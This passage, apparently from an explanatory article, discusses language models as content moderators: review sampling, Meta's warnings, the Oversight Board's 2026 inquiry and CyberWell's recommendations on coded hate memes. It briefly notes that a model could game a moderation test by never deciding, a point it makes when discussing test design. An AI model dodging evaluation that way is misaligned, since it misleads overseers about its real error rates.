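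The same study finds it much more feasible to prevent 80 percent of the engagement with hateful tweets, which means reviewing the popular ones first. This would have worked well for a widely viewed post like the Knin cartoon. It helps less when the software removes a joke by somebody with 50 followers. Reviewing flagged posts also can't find the hateful memes that the model missed, so a platform would still have to check a random sample of unflagged posts.

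A warning makes a model's wrong verdict less harmful, though it doesn't change the verdict. Meta has warned people whose post was very likely to break a rule and let them delete it and post again. The Oversight Board reports that Meta issued such warnings about more than 100 million posts in 12 weeks of 2023. A warning lets someone who didn't know a code learn about it without a penalty, but people who do know the code can ignore it.

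A platform shouldn't judge warnings by how many posts people withdraw, because some people will get nervous and withdraw harmless jokes. It would need to count withdrawals of hateful and harmless posts separately, as it does with flags. Warning labels for viewers have a further drawback for coded memes, because people who would have missed the code learn it from a label that explains it.

An assistant can ask the user a question before it decides. In the study of standing instructions, telling models to clarify unclear requests raised the share of answers that did so from 32 to 47 percent. Gupta and Tanwisuth point out that evaluations often score a clarifying question as a refusal. A test of moderation should record "needs more context" as a separate outcome. It should also report how often the model uses that outcome, because a model could avoid every error by never deciding.

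### The Oversight Board's 2026 inquiry

The Oversight Board is now considering many of these questions in its inquiry into language models as moderators, which opened on 1 October 2026. The Board sees several possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and less distressing work for human reviewers. It also sees risks from bias and invented facts, in addition to the trouble with humor and coded language that its co-chairs had already pointed out.

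The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new moderation system and will use what it learned in a report with guidance for the whole industry. The Board asked the public how language models compare with existing classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a case to a person, and how a model can use context without bias. It also asked for advice on images and video, appeals, and ways to test and audit the systems.

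A fair comparison would have the old and new systems judge the same posts and would publish H and F for each. Meta claims that its newer systems make fewer mistakes than people and find more violations, which is promising. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the systems have improved on both errors rather than just moved the threshold. The Board's confidential access could let it check whether this is also true of humor and coded hate, but outsiders could verify its conclusions only if it published the rates.

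In its October response, CyberWell (2026) warned that coded language, humor and disclaimers can make harmful content look benign to a model that lacks context. One example is an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "6 million" and a juice box emoji. This video is an easier case than the one from Brandenburg because a model that didn't know what the emoji meant would still have strong evidence against it.

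In a news release summarising its five recommendations, CyberWell said companies should work with subject experts on training and testing, and should moderate comments, usernames and audio as well as posts. It said they should also test their models on dialect, slang, irony and coded language, set clear rules for sending difficult cases to people, and report regularly on error rates and appeals.

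The recommendation on error rates is the most useful for measurement, if companies publish the rates of missed hate and over-flagging separately and for each kind of content. CyberWell, which itself develops evaluation tools and datasets for platforms, also wants companies to test models on real examples, but the examples in its news release are all hateful or violent posts. A model that flagged every juice box, hateful or not, would pass a test made up only of such posts.
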